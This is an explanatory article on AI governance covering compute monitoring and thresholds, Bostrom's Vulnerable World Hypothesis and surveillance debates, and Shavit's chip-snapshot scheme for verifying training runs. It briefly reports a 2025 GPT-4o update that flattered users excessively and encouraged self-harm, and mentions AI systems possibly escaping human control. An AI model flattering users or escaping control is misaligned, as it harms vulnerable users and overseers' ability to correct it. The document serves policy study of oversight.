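# Monitoring AI development, and the choice between protecting society and equipping it to protect itself

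## Two strategies: watching AI development and strengthening society's defences

Protective oversight and distributed self-defence are two broad strategies for limiting the harm that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do. In protective oversight, a central body, usually a government or a group of governments, monitors and restricts dangerous activity, for example by tracking the specialised chips that AI companies buy. In distributed self-defence, many people and institutions have the tools, knowledge and access to protect themselves. For example, a hospital keeps backups offline, or a volunteer programmer uses an AI model to find flaws in her own code. The two strategies often support each other, but some measures serve one and weaken the other, and people disagree most about those.

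Some of these harms are already occurring, and others are feared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for governments, records that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use AI in their operations. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The experts also discuss AI systems escaping human control, but judged that the systems of early 2026 were not capable of this.

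### How developers make and release a model

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is a neural network, which consists of a very large number of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the weights together make up the trained model. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. They then run the data through the network, and a training program adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors, for instance in predicting the next word of a sentence. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with chosen examples and with rewards for good answers. The whole computation is called a training run. Developing a leading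 system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Training an AI model produces a file of numbers. Running that file to answer a question, called inference, takes far less hardware than producing it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips.

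A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let people use the model through an app or a programming interface. Every request then passes through machines the developer controls, so the developer can screen requests, close accounts, and repair or withdraw the model. Alternatively, it can publish the weights, which lets anyone download the open-weight model, run it on their own computers and alter it. Researchers can examine it closely, speakers of minority languages can adapt it, and firms can use it without sending sensitive data to a third party. Users can also remove its safeguards by training it further, or simply by leaving off the filters that came with it.

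*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it served from its own machines. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier one. In August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI cannot recall that model. A website can stop offering the file, which will deter casual users, but existing copies will keep working and their owners can share them. The same is true of weights stolen from a company. However, serving and retraining the largest open-weight models takes expertise and resources, so the risk of their misuse lies mainly with well-resourced groups, according to *Frontier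 Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

### Why chips became the favoured point of observation

A regulator who wants to notice a dangerous model before copies of it spread has few options besides monitoring compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run a model. Data, algorithms and finished weights are information, which is easy to copy once someone has downloaded it. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Skilled researchers are hard to count in any meaningful way, and civil liberties rightly limit how closely a state may track them. Observing or restricting AI development through chips and data centres is called compute governance, and Sastry and colleagues base the case for it on four properties of compute.

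Outsiders can detect large computing clusters. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, a widely used Nvidia design, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling, and large data centres need permits and a substantial power supply. The research institute Epoch AI tracks AI data centres through satellite images and permit records. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), it estimated that the Huawei site, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Outsiders can learn much less about what the machines are doing. Ansari points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that power consumption alone does not distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling.

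Computing power is also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, as a last resort by disconnecting it. While one customer is using a chip, nobody else can have the same computing time.

Compute can be measured because inspectors can count chips and each type of chip has a known speed. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetical step such as one multiplication. Training compute is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the seconds they run. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 a week. At that speed, about 5,300 A100s would need ten weeks to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP. In practice the run would take longer, because chips seldom reach full speed.

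Finally, its supply chain is concentrated. ASML is the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, and TSMC makes the large majority of advanced AI chips. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre AI chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Ownership is concentrated too. By Epoch AI's count, five companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This property looks the least permanent of the four. The Horinger data centre runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Ansari warns that the period in which concentrated manufacturing makes hardware controls practical is getting shorter.

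### Compute thresholds and what they stand for

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or monitoring apply. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, uses 10^25 FLOP. The reasoning relies on scaling laws, which describe how models have become predictably better at their training task as developers have used more compute. This improvement has tended to bring wider capabilities, and more capable models can do more damage when someone misuses them or when they fail. A threshold is also convenient because a developer can estimate the compute before training starts, when there is no model yet to test.

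Still, regulators care about danger, which compute measures only indirectly. Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds, call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They would use a threshold only as an initial filter. A developer whose model crossed it would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the safeguards required would depend more on the test results than on the FLOP count.

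Recent models show that training compute can be a poor guide to capability. OpenAI used less of it for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any model before it, but assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller competitors, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* A specialised model, such as one trained on biological data, may be dangerous with a fraction of the compute. A developer can also improve a finished model's performance by letting it compute for longer at inference, when it answers each question. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules for inference, found that every existing threshold regime counts training compute and none imposes a duty based on inference.

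Developers often do not publish how much compute they used to train a model, so outsiders have to estimate it from hardware, cost or test scores. When Epoch AI checked its method of estimating compute from test scores against models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its mid-2025 list has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, plus 22 that it thought were below that threshold but could not confidently place there.

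A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which amounts to a tenfold increase roughly every seventeen months. GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month* that, by December 2025, a single site could perform that much computation every day or two. This growth is a reason to raise the threshold if regulators want to concentrate on the few most advanced models. But better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements that would prohibit training runs at levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. This thousandfold range reflects different judgements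 about how dangerous AI is, and better measurement of compute would not remove it.

### What an overseer can watch

Proposals for monitoring differ in what they would have someone observe. There are five main candidates:

- Chips. An international registry, one of the ideas that Sastry and colleagues explore, would record who holds AI chips.
- Training runs. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. An inspector (the verifier) could later check the snapshots against training records that the developer (the prover) has to keep.
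- Cloud customers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains. A know-your-customer rule would make the company that rents out chips establish who its customers are. It could also add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total nears a threshold, without reading the customer's data or code.
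- Developers. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before their release, by agreement with the companies.
- Users. A company that hosts a model can scan the requests it receives and close the account of someone who keeps asking for help with a weapon.

A chip registry mostly affects large companies, whereas scanning requests affects everyone who types a question. The registry shows who has chips but little about how they use them, and a developer's scanning misses people who run an open-weight model on their own machines.

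### The choice between the strategies

The argument for protective oversight is that some harms may be too large or too fast for their victims to repair, so somebody has to detect and prevent them. But oversight reduces privacy and the freedom to do research, and it gives the overseer power over everyone else. The argument for distributed self-defence is that prevention will sometimes fail, and that a society in which many people can find and repair weaknesses does not depend on one overseer being competent and honest. Its main drawback is that attackers also get the tools and knowledge given to everyone, and some attacks may have no affordable defence.

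Self-defence does not always require access to powerful AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term societal resilience for a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks, and many of its examples are ordinary precautions such as two-step logins, offline backups and stockpiles of vaccines. There is little evidence so far on how well these measures work against AI-related harms. Some of them also involve monitoring. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen both the sequences and the customers. The two strategies therefore differ in who holds the means of protection, and the same tool may serve either.

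Jeremy Howard, a programmer and co-founder of the machine learning teaching group fast.ai, wrote in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), "The balance between defending society and empowering society to defend itself is delicate." He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper from the same year that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models.

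AI models can already find flaws in software. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and in 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent reportedly foiled attackers who were about to exploit a flaw. A new model that was much better at this would report the same flaw to whoever asked, so the program's maintainer could use the report to write a repair, while a criminal could use it to break in.

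Under protective oversight, the developer would keep the weights private and admit only approved users. This would keep the tool from criminals until they have something similar, but it would also keep it from the volunteers and small firms who maintain much of the world's software, so they would have to wait for someone else to find their mistakes. Under distributed self-defence, the developer would give everyone access, perhaps by publishing the weights. Maintainers and attackers could then both start work at once, and attackers need only one machine whose owner has not yet installed the fix.

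The developer can also combine the two strategies by sharing the model with defenders first. Hospitals, banks, power companies and the maintainers of important software get early access, so they can find and repair what weaknesses they can before the wider release. The developer checks identities and monitors use, as it would under oversight, but those at risk do the repairs themselves, as they would under self-defence. Someone still has to decide who counts as a defender, and small projects are easy to overlook. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, so defenders may have only months before attackers can download something comparable.

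## The argument that dangerous technology may require surveillance

A widely cited argument for protective oversight concerns technology in general and mentions AI only in passing. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea or invention. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. He adds that people cannot uninvent a technology once they have discovered it.

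His main example is a hypothetical nuclear bomb that anyone could make from a piece of metal, two sheets of glass and a battery. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. A government that learned of the easy method early could close its physics departments, but the expelled students would try to guess the secret, and scientists abroad would discover it independently. The government could also confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs. Eventually someone would destroy a city out of hatred, for ransom, or out of curiosity.

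Similar fears predate Bostrom's paper. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* traces an early version of the idea to Bertrand Russell's 1945 speech in the House of Lords about the atomic bomb.

### The hypothesis and four kinds of vulnerability

The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This is Bostrom's name for the present world order, and he defines it by three features:

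- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make a crime virtually impossible, even one that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

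He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity.

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability and gives each a nickname:

- Type-1, "easy nukes". A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want mass destruction can bring it about. They need not work together, since hundreds of people could each destroy one city.
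- Type-2a, "safe first strike". Powerful actors, usually states, are able to cause devastation and have strong incentives to do it. If missile submarines had been easy to track during the Cold War, each superpower might have concluded that it had to attack first.
- Type-2b, "worse global warming". A great many people each gain from a slightly harmful action, and the harm adds up.
- Type-0, "surprising strangelets". Well-meaning people go ahead with a technology after ordinary checks, and a danger they missed causes the disaster. The nickname refers to a hypothetical physics experiment that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. A real miscalculation, though a survivable one, occurred in 1954, when American scientists expected a bomb test to yield 6 megatons and it yielded 15.

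### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

Bostrom considers milder remedies and finds that none works in general. Halting all technological development is unrealistic, and he would count the resulting permanent stagnation as a catastrophe in itself. Secrecy fails when other people rediscover the idea. Controls on materials fail when the materials are already widely available, and punishment does not deter someone who is willing to die.

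He also doesn't expect much from making people more peaceful. He guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people, a billion, or everyone, and if it could kill everyone, one remaining fanatic would be enough to do it.

The two remaining measures are preventive policing reliable enough to stop any individual or small group from carrying out an act of mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to stop states from using such technologies or tolerating their use. Some dangers would require both. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, one country without adequate controls would put all the others at risk.

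To show what intensive policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", using deliberately Orwellian names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. When something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer, ask for a better view or send the police. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide names and faces until an investigation needs them.

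Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of global economic output if the price fell to about US$140 per person per year. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is an assumption about future prices, and he does not estimate what the equipment or staff would cost. He adds that the system might save money because it would also prevent ordinary crime.

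Bostrom leaves open whether anyone should build such a surveillance system. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He thinks the case for surveillance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and weighs it against the risks he lists. Despots could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views. People who thought they were always on the record might become guarded and conventional. A world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He suggests that a practical effort might begin with narrower steps, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories and stricter customer checks by biotechnology suppliers.

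Bostrom's point about timing is harder to reconcile with such modest steps. A surveillance system on this scale would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might come with only days or hours of warning, so a government that waited for clear evidence could be too late. He suggests that a government might build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, but acknowledges that this "turnkey totalitarianism" is a risk even if nobody intends to activate it.

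### How small probabilities add up

Bostrom notes that when many people can each independently take an action, the chance that at least one of them does approaches certainty as their number grows. The figures below illustrate this and are not estimates of any real risk.

Suppose that a million people could each cause a catastrophe, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is about 63% (one minus 0.999999 raised to the millionth power). If the police stop 99% of attempts, each person's chance of succeeding falls to one in 100 million, and the chance of at least one catastrophe that year falls to about 1%.

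| People with the means | Chance that each one tries | Attempts stopped | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | None | 63% |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 99% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | None | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | None | 1% |
| 8 billion | 1 in 1 million | 99% | Almost 100% |

Policing is only one way to reduce the risk from 63% to 1%. Restricting the technology to 10,000 people has the same effect, and so does a hundredfold fall in the number of people who would misuse it. A vaccine that makes 99% of attempts fail also reduces the risk as much as police who intercept 99% of them, so distributed self-defence could, in principle, be as effective as surveillance.

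The last row shows why Bostrom insists on extreme reliability. If everyone on Earth had the means, stopping 99% of attempts would still leave about 80 successful ones a year. To reduce the risk of a successful attempt to 1% a year, the police could miss no more than one attempt in 800,000. Over a century, a 1% annual risk becomes a 63% risk.

Real attempts would not be independent of one another, although the calculation assumes they are. One attack might inspire others, and a plotter who found a gap in the surveillance could tell other plotters. On the other hand, a single good defence might defeat every attempt.

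### False alarms

The police would also have to pick out the plotter from everyone else. Suppose their detector wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. Among the same million people, it will flag about 1,000 who are innocent and, on average, at most one who is not. Almost everyone it flags is therefore harmless. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, and it affects even accurate tests when they look for something very rare. Screening eight billion people would produce about eight million false alarms, and repeating the screening daily at the same error rate would produce that many every day.

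How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. In the Panopticon, an officer first looks at the video, so in most false alarms the wearer would lose some privacy and perhaps have an awkward conversation. But the officers would have to dismiss nearly all of the 1,000 without also dismissing the plotter.

Bostrom also considers a harsher policy, under which a state locks up anyone who seems to have more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. He thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The detector in this example would fail even that standard, because it flags a thousand innocent people for every real plotter.

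### Whether anyone would do it, and whether defences would hold

Catherine Brewer argues in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* (2022) that few people want a global catastrophe. Governments can sometimes negotiate with terrorists who have a political aim. They cannot negotiate with a cult that wants destruction for its own sake, but such groups are smaller and probably less competent. Brewer also points out that terrible acts already seem feasible and some people want to commit them, yet the worst has not happened. Either catastrophes are harder to cause than they look, the people who want them are less capable than we imagine, or existing precautions work better than we think.

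Bostrom's argument needs only a few people who can't be deterred. He thinks it plausible that there is more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, reaches a similar conclusion even though he is a libertarian and was looking for a way to refute it. He argues that people are so diverse that, among eight billion, somebody will think destroying everything is a good idea. The reassuring record so far also comes from a time when the means of mass destruction were scarce.

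Nobody has measured the one-in-a-million figure, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If the true figure were one in 100 million, the million people would pose no more danger without any policing than they do with policing in the example. The difficulty of the technology also matters. Bostrom himself thinks that most cities might survive if building a small nuclear bomb took a five-person team a year. The same reasoning would not apply to a pathogen that took as much effort to make but could kill billions in one release.

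More evidence may not settle the disagreement. Nielsen (2023) explains in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way because it is about all possible future technologies. He calls the rival view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that civilisation is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing and governance. He took something like this for granted for most of his life but has come to doubt it, partly because nuclear weapons would have seemed absurd to anyone who did not know the physics. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is more sceptical that technology is making the world vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes.

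Defences may also arrive in time. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* (Tabarrok, 2022) argues that broad and rapid technological progress can lower the risk, because researchers who pursue many lines of work at once are more likely to find a remedy before the danger appears or soon afterwards. Nielsen adds that a technology's danger depends on its surroundings. Fire, for example, is less dangerous where there are firefighters and fire-resistant materials.

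Bostrom agrees that a vulnerability closes once people can afford adequate protection. He recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which overlaps with the programme known as defensive acceleration, but he is doubtful about cases in which protection remains much harder than attack. Huemer thinks protection is usually much harder, and recalls that the US defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviet Union that America would answer a missile shield by building more missiles. Adding a missile cost less than adding the means to destroy one. This single arms race does not show that attackers have the advantage in biology or computing. But even after a defence is invented, it has to be distributed. An attacker may need to release a virus only once, whereas a vaccine has to reach most of the population.

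In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković instead proposes mapping how possible technologies depend on one another, so that governments could identify the dangerous ones before they are invented and steer research away from them. Bostrom would welcome some of this as risk assessment, but he points out that assessment reduces risk only if it leads to some other measure. It could also increase risk, since a good map of dangerous inventions would help an attacker.

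### Who would control the system

Even a surveillance system that worked might fall into the wrong hands. Brewer expects that people who wanted to do harm would try to get jobs administering it. Governments would also be tempted to extend it to lesser offences, because watching for more would cost them little once they had paid for the equipment. A semi-authoritarian leader could use it against peaceful protesters. And if the public believed the system had removed the danger, other precautions might lapse.

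Bostrom proposes several safeguards. Software and human supervisors would monitor the freedom officers. Several independent bodies would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one built in a panic. He admits that more work is needed to determine whether such safeguards would hold in practice.

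Nielsen would make that question a research programme, which he calls provably beneficial surveillance. It would seek very strong guarantees, mathematical where possible, that a surveillance system suppresses catastrophic risks and leaves people at least as free as they are today. He is encouraged that most existing surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, because it suggests that designers have not yet tried some obvious improvements. The programme does not yet have a design for such a system. Institutional safeguards also depend on officials obeying the rules, and might not survive a leader who used AI to seize power.

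A world government with these powers could itself devastate civilisation. Huemer observes that, until now, only governments have been able to kill more than thousands of people. Tabarrok concludes that a global surveillance state might not reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) and might even increase it. *Democratising Risk* uses "response risk" for the possibility that remedies for existential risk will do more harm than good.

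Ćirković adds that totalitarian rule may create more of the people its police are looking for. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who is so embittered by the Cultural Revolution that she invites aliens to invade Earth. The effect is plausible, but a fictional example is not evidence of how common it is.

Bostrom replies in part by limiting the powers he proposes. The police would need the power to suppress only acts that nearly everyone condemns, and global institutions would need authority only over conflicts that could end in devastation. States could go on disagreeing about everything else. He also thinks that general protection might be worth some added risk of totalitarianism. Whether it is depends on how likely a black ball and lasting tyranny are, and nobody knows how to estimate either well. He concedes that a single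 superpower able to impose its will on everyone would in theory meet the need, which will not reassure his critics. His argument supports monitoring a few dangerous materials and activities, where a mistake would do limited harm, more firmly than it supports monitoring everyone.

### Which vulnerabilities AI resembles

Current AI risks resemble several of Bostrom's types of vulnerability in structure, but no harm from AI so far has come anywhere near his threshold for devastation.

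Misuse by individuals is closest to Type-1. The clearest example would be a novice using a model to help make a biological weapon. Publishing a model's weights gives more people permanent access to whatever help it can provide. However, someone with a model's instructions still needs materials and equipment, so suppliers can check their customers without anyone watching the whole population.

Competition between AI developers resembles Type-2a, as Bostrom notes. The leader in a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. Bostrom also lists AI and swarms of killer drones among the technologies that might one day give a state an incentive to strike first.

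If a developer lost control of an AI system after going ahead because of its rivals, the underlying problem would be the race, which fits Type-2a. If all the developers would have gone ahead anyway because their tests had missed the danger, it would be a Type-0 accident. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* describes a related danger, in which complex systems become fragile and their failures combine into a collapse. Surveillance of individuals would do little about either danger, since nobody would be plotting to cause it.

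The smaller harms that AI companies impose on everyone else also somewhat resemble Type-2b. Nielsen mentions misinformation and bias, and suggests that governments could tax such harms, much as they might tax carbon emissions.

Watching individuals would therefore help mainly against misuse. Bostrom doubts that it would do much about rivalry between states and thinks it could make that rivalry worse, because the deadliest wars have depended on governments that firmly controlled their own populations. In a race among a few companies and governments, each needs to know what AI systems the others are training. Inspectors could learn some of that from chips and data centres, without making anyone wear a camera.

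## Checking a training run from the chips that performed it

Companies or governments that agree to limit their training runs need a way to tell whether the others are keeping the agreement. Otherwise, a party that holds back may lose ground to one that secretly doesn't. For now, regulators depend on the compute figures that developers choose to report. Ansari found that none of the policies of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom included an independent technical means of checking those figures.

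Looking at a data centre from outside would not show whether a training run is forbidden, because forbidden and permitted runs need the same machines. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, since the centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Shavit used their work as a model for a 2023 design for checking training runs, and much of the later research builds on that design. In outline, AI chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights, developers keep records that can account for the snapshots, and inspectors examine a random sample of chips whose owners they know.

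The inspectors (the verifier) might work for a national regulator, a rival government or an international agency. Shavit assumes that the developer (the prover) will break a rule only if it can still appear to comply, and that it may have help from a government's hackers. The same checks could support many kinds of rule. A regulator might limit the total compute of a run, forbid training data that contain code for attacking software, or require permission for any model that scores above a certain level on a test.

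### What a chip records

A frontier model is too large for one chip's memory, so developers divide its weights among many chips. Each chip holds a portion called a shard, made up of millions or billions of numbers that change with every training step. The shard in a chip's memory at any moment therefore reflects all the training up to that point.

In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (the basic software that controls it) pauses the chip at random moments and copies the shard to the developer's own storage. In his examples, each chip does this once every ten days on average. The firmware also computes a short code from the copy, called a hash. The same data always produce the same hash, and nobody can feasibly construct different data that produce it. The chip either keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can alter, or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. If the inspectors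 later ask for the shard, they can use the hash to confirm that the developer has supplied the right one.

This works only if the chip refuses to run firmware that lacks the logging function. Nvidia has used a similar restriction to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. A harder problem is that AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no straightforward way to distinguish it from training. He concludes that some chips would have to be exempt for now. Inspectors could then rule out forbidden runs only on the monitored chips.

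### Tracing the weights back to a training run

A shard is a list of numbers that does not show even how large the whole model is. The developer therefore has to explain how it was produced by providing a training transcript, which contains the data in the order the model saw them, the settings of the training program, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved during training. Training is almost deterministic, so the same data and settings produce nearly the same weights. A true transcript should therefore lead to the recorded shard, while the transcript of a different run almost certainly would not.

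The inspectors could test a transcript by repeating the entire run, but they would need as much computing power as the developer had used. Shavit instead adapts proof of learning, a technique that Hengrui Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to help developers prove that they had trained a particular model. The check has three steps:

1. The verifier selects some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. In each pair, k training steps separate the earlier weights from the later ones.
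2. It loads the earlier weights and repeats those k steps with the data listed in the transcript.
3. It measures the distance between the resulting weights and the later checkpoint, and accepts the transcript for that stretch if the distance is below a small tolerance, ε.

The tolerance is necessary because tiny differences between machines make even an honest repetition drift slightly.

Jia and colleagues wanted to stop someone who had copied a finished model from claiming to have trained it. Unlike that person, a developer with something to hide knows the model's real training history, and might be willing to spend more compute on inventing a false one than the run itself took. Catching such a developer requires a stricter test, which Shavit calls a "proof of training transcript". A good protocol would accept honest transcripts with high probability. In his terms, it would also be J-efficient,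 meaning that the verifier needs at most time J to check a transcript, and F-hard, meaning that no one can, in less than time F, fake a substantially different transcript that reliably passes. Ideally J would be small enough for routine use, and F large enough that cheating was not worthwhile.

In 2023, nobody had a provably secure protocol for checking a training run. Other researchers had already defeated the original proof-of-learning checks, and Shavit left that problem to later work. In April 2026, Ansari still listed proof of training among the ideas that are technically plausible but lack a working prototype. Inspectors would have some advantages, though. They could require the developer to record a hash of its data and settings before the run, when it could not yet know which weights would result. They could also keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy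 Agency (IAEA) does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

### What the inspectors learn

A transcript contains some of a company's most valuable secrets and perhaps other people's private data, so the developer at first gives the inspectors only hashes of its contents. Later, the developer loads the originals into a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The cluster checks that the originals match the hashes, repeats the selected stretches of training, and runs whatever tests the rule requires. It then reports whether the developer has passed.

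The inspectors learn which chips the developer owns, whether it truthfully reported what the chips were used for, and whether that use was within the rules. They may also need a few technical details, such as how much the weights changed between checkpoints. They do not see the training data, the weights or the settings.

This check therefore depends heavily on the trusted cluster. Zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could in principle replace it, but they are far too slow for long calculations with billions of weights. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". They point out that AI code and weights may be among a government's most closely guarded secrets by the time countries need such checks,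 comparable to the locations of its nuclear weapons. A government might well refuse to load them into a machine that a rival had helped to set up.

The scheme would also burden organisations that never train a large model. A shard from a small experiment looks much like a shard from a huge model, so the owner of a monitored chip would have to be able to produce a transcript for any run on it. Each checkpoint in a transcript can take up terabytes. Shavit would exempt the few individuals who buy data-centre chips. He also expects developers to accept a 1% increase in training costs much more readily than a 20% increase, and suggests looking for cheaper tests that would trigger a full check only when something seemed wrong.

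### How many chips to inspect

In principle, chips could report their hashes over the internet, so nobody would need to visit them. But an owner has unlimited physical access to its chips and, with enough skill, can defeat their built-in protections. Doing so usually leaves physical damage, so Shavit wants inspectors to examine a sample of the chips in person. They check each chip's serial number, which also shows that the owner has not sold the chip, then read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. An owner that does not want inspectors in its data centre can send the servers to a neutral site. Refusing any inspection arouses suspicion, as it does when a company refuses a financial audit.

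The inspectors can draw a random sample only if they know which chips exist. Shavit proposes tracking each chip from the factory to its current owner in an international directory. He considers this feasible because, in 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient training.

A single incriminating snapshot is enough to reveal a forbidden run, so inspectors can leave most chips alone. In each monitoring period they need to examine at least s chips, where

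s = [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm / T)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- p is the probability of detection that the inspectors want.
- H is the number of FLOP above which a training run counts as large.
- a is the number of FLOP that one chip can perform in a day.
- T is the length of the training run in days.
- C is the number of chips the developer owns.
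- f is the average number of snapshots each chip saves per day.
- Tm is the length of a monitoring period in days. The inspectors aim to detect a run within this time of its end.

A run of H FLOP that lasts T days needs at least H/(aT) chips, so H/(aTC) is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in it. The expression 1 − e^(−f × Tm) is the chance that this chip saved at least one snapshot during the monitoring period. Multiplying the two gives the chance that a single inspection finds evidence. The logarithms in the formula convert this into the number of inspections needed to reach probability p, and Tm/T divides those inspections among the monitoring periods within the run.

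Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips, each able to perform 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day, which is roughly the full speed of an Nvidia H100. The inspectors want a 90% chance of detecting a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP that lasts a year. Such a run needs at least 314 of the chips, so a randomly chosen chip has a 0.31% chance of having taken part. With 0.1 snapshots a day and a monitoring period of 30 days, about 95% of the participating chips will have saved at least one snapshot, so each inspection has a 0.30% chance of finding evidence. The inspectors therefore need about 63 inspections a month, or 771 a year, which is less than 1% of the developer's chips. Their chance of detecting the run is only about 17% after one month but reaches 90% after a year.

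Strictly, the calculation applies only to runs of at least twice H, because snapshots from the first H FLOP don't show whether the developer continued past that point. Inspectors who want the same confidence at the legal limit have to set H at half that limit, which roughly doubles the number of inspections. Smaller runs are also much harder to find. To detect one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, inspectors would have to examine about 24,300 of the 100,000 chips each year.

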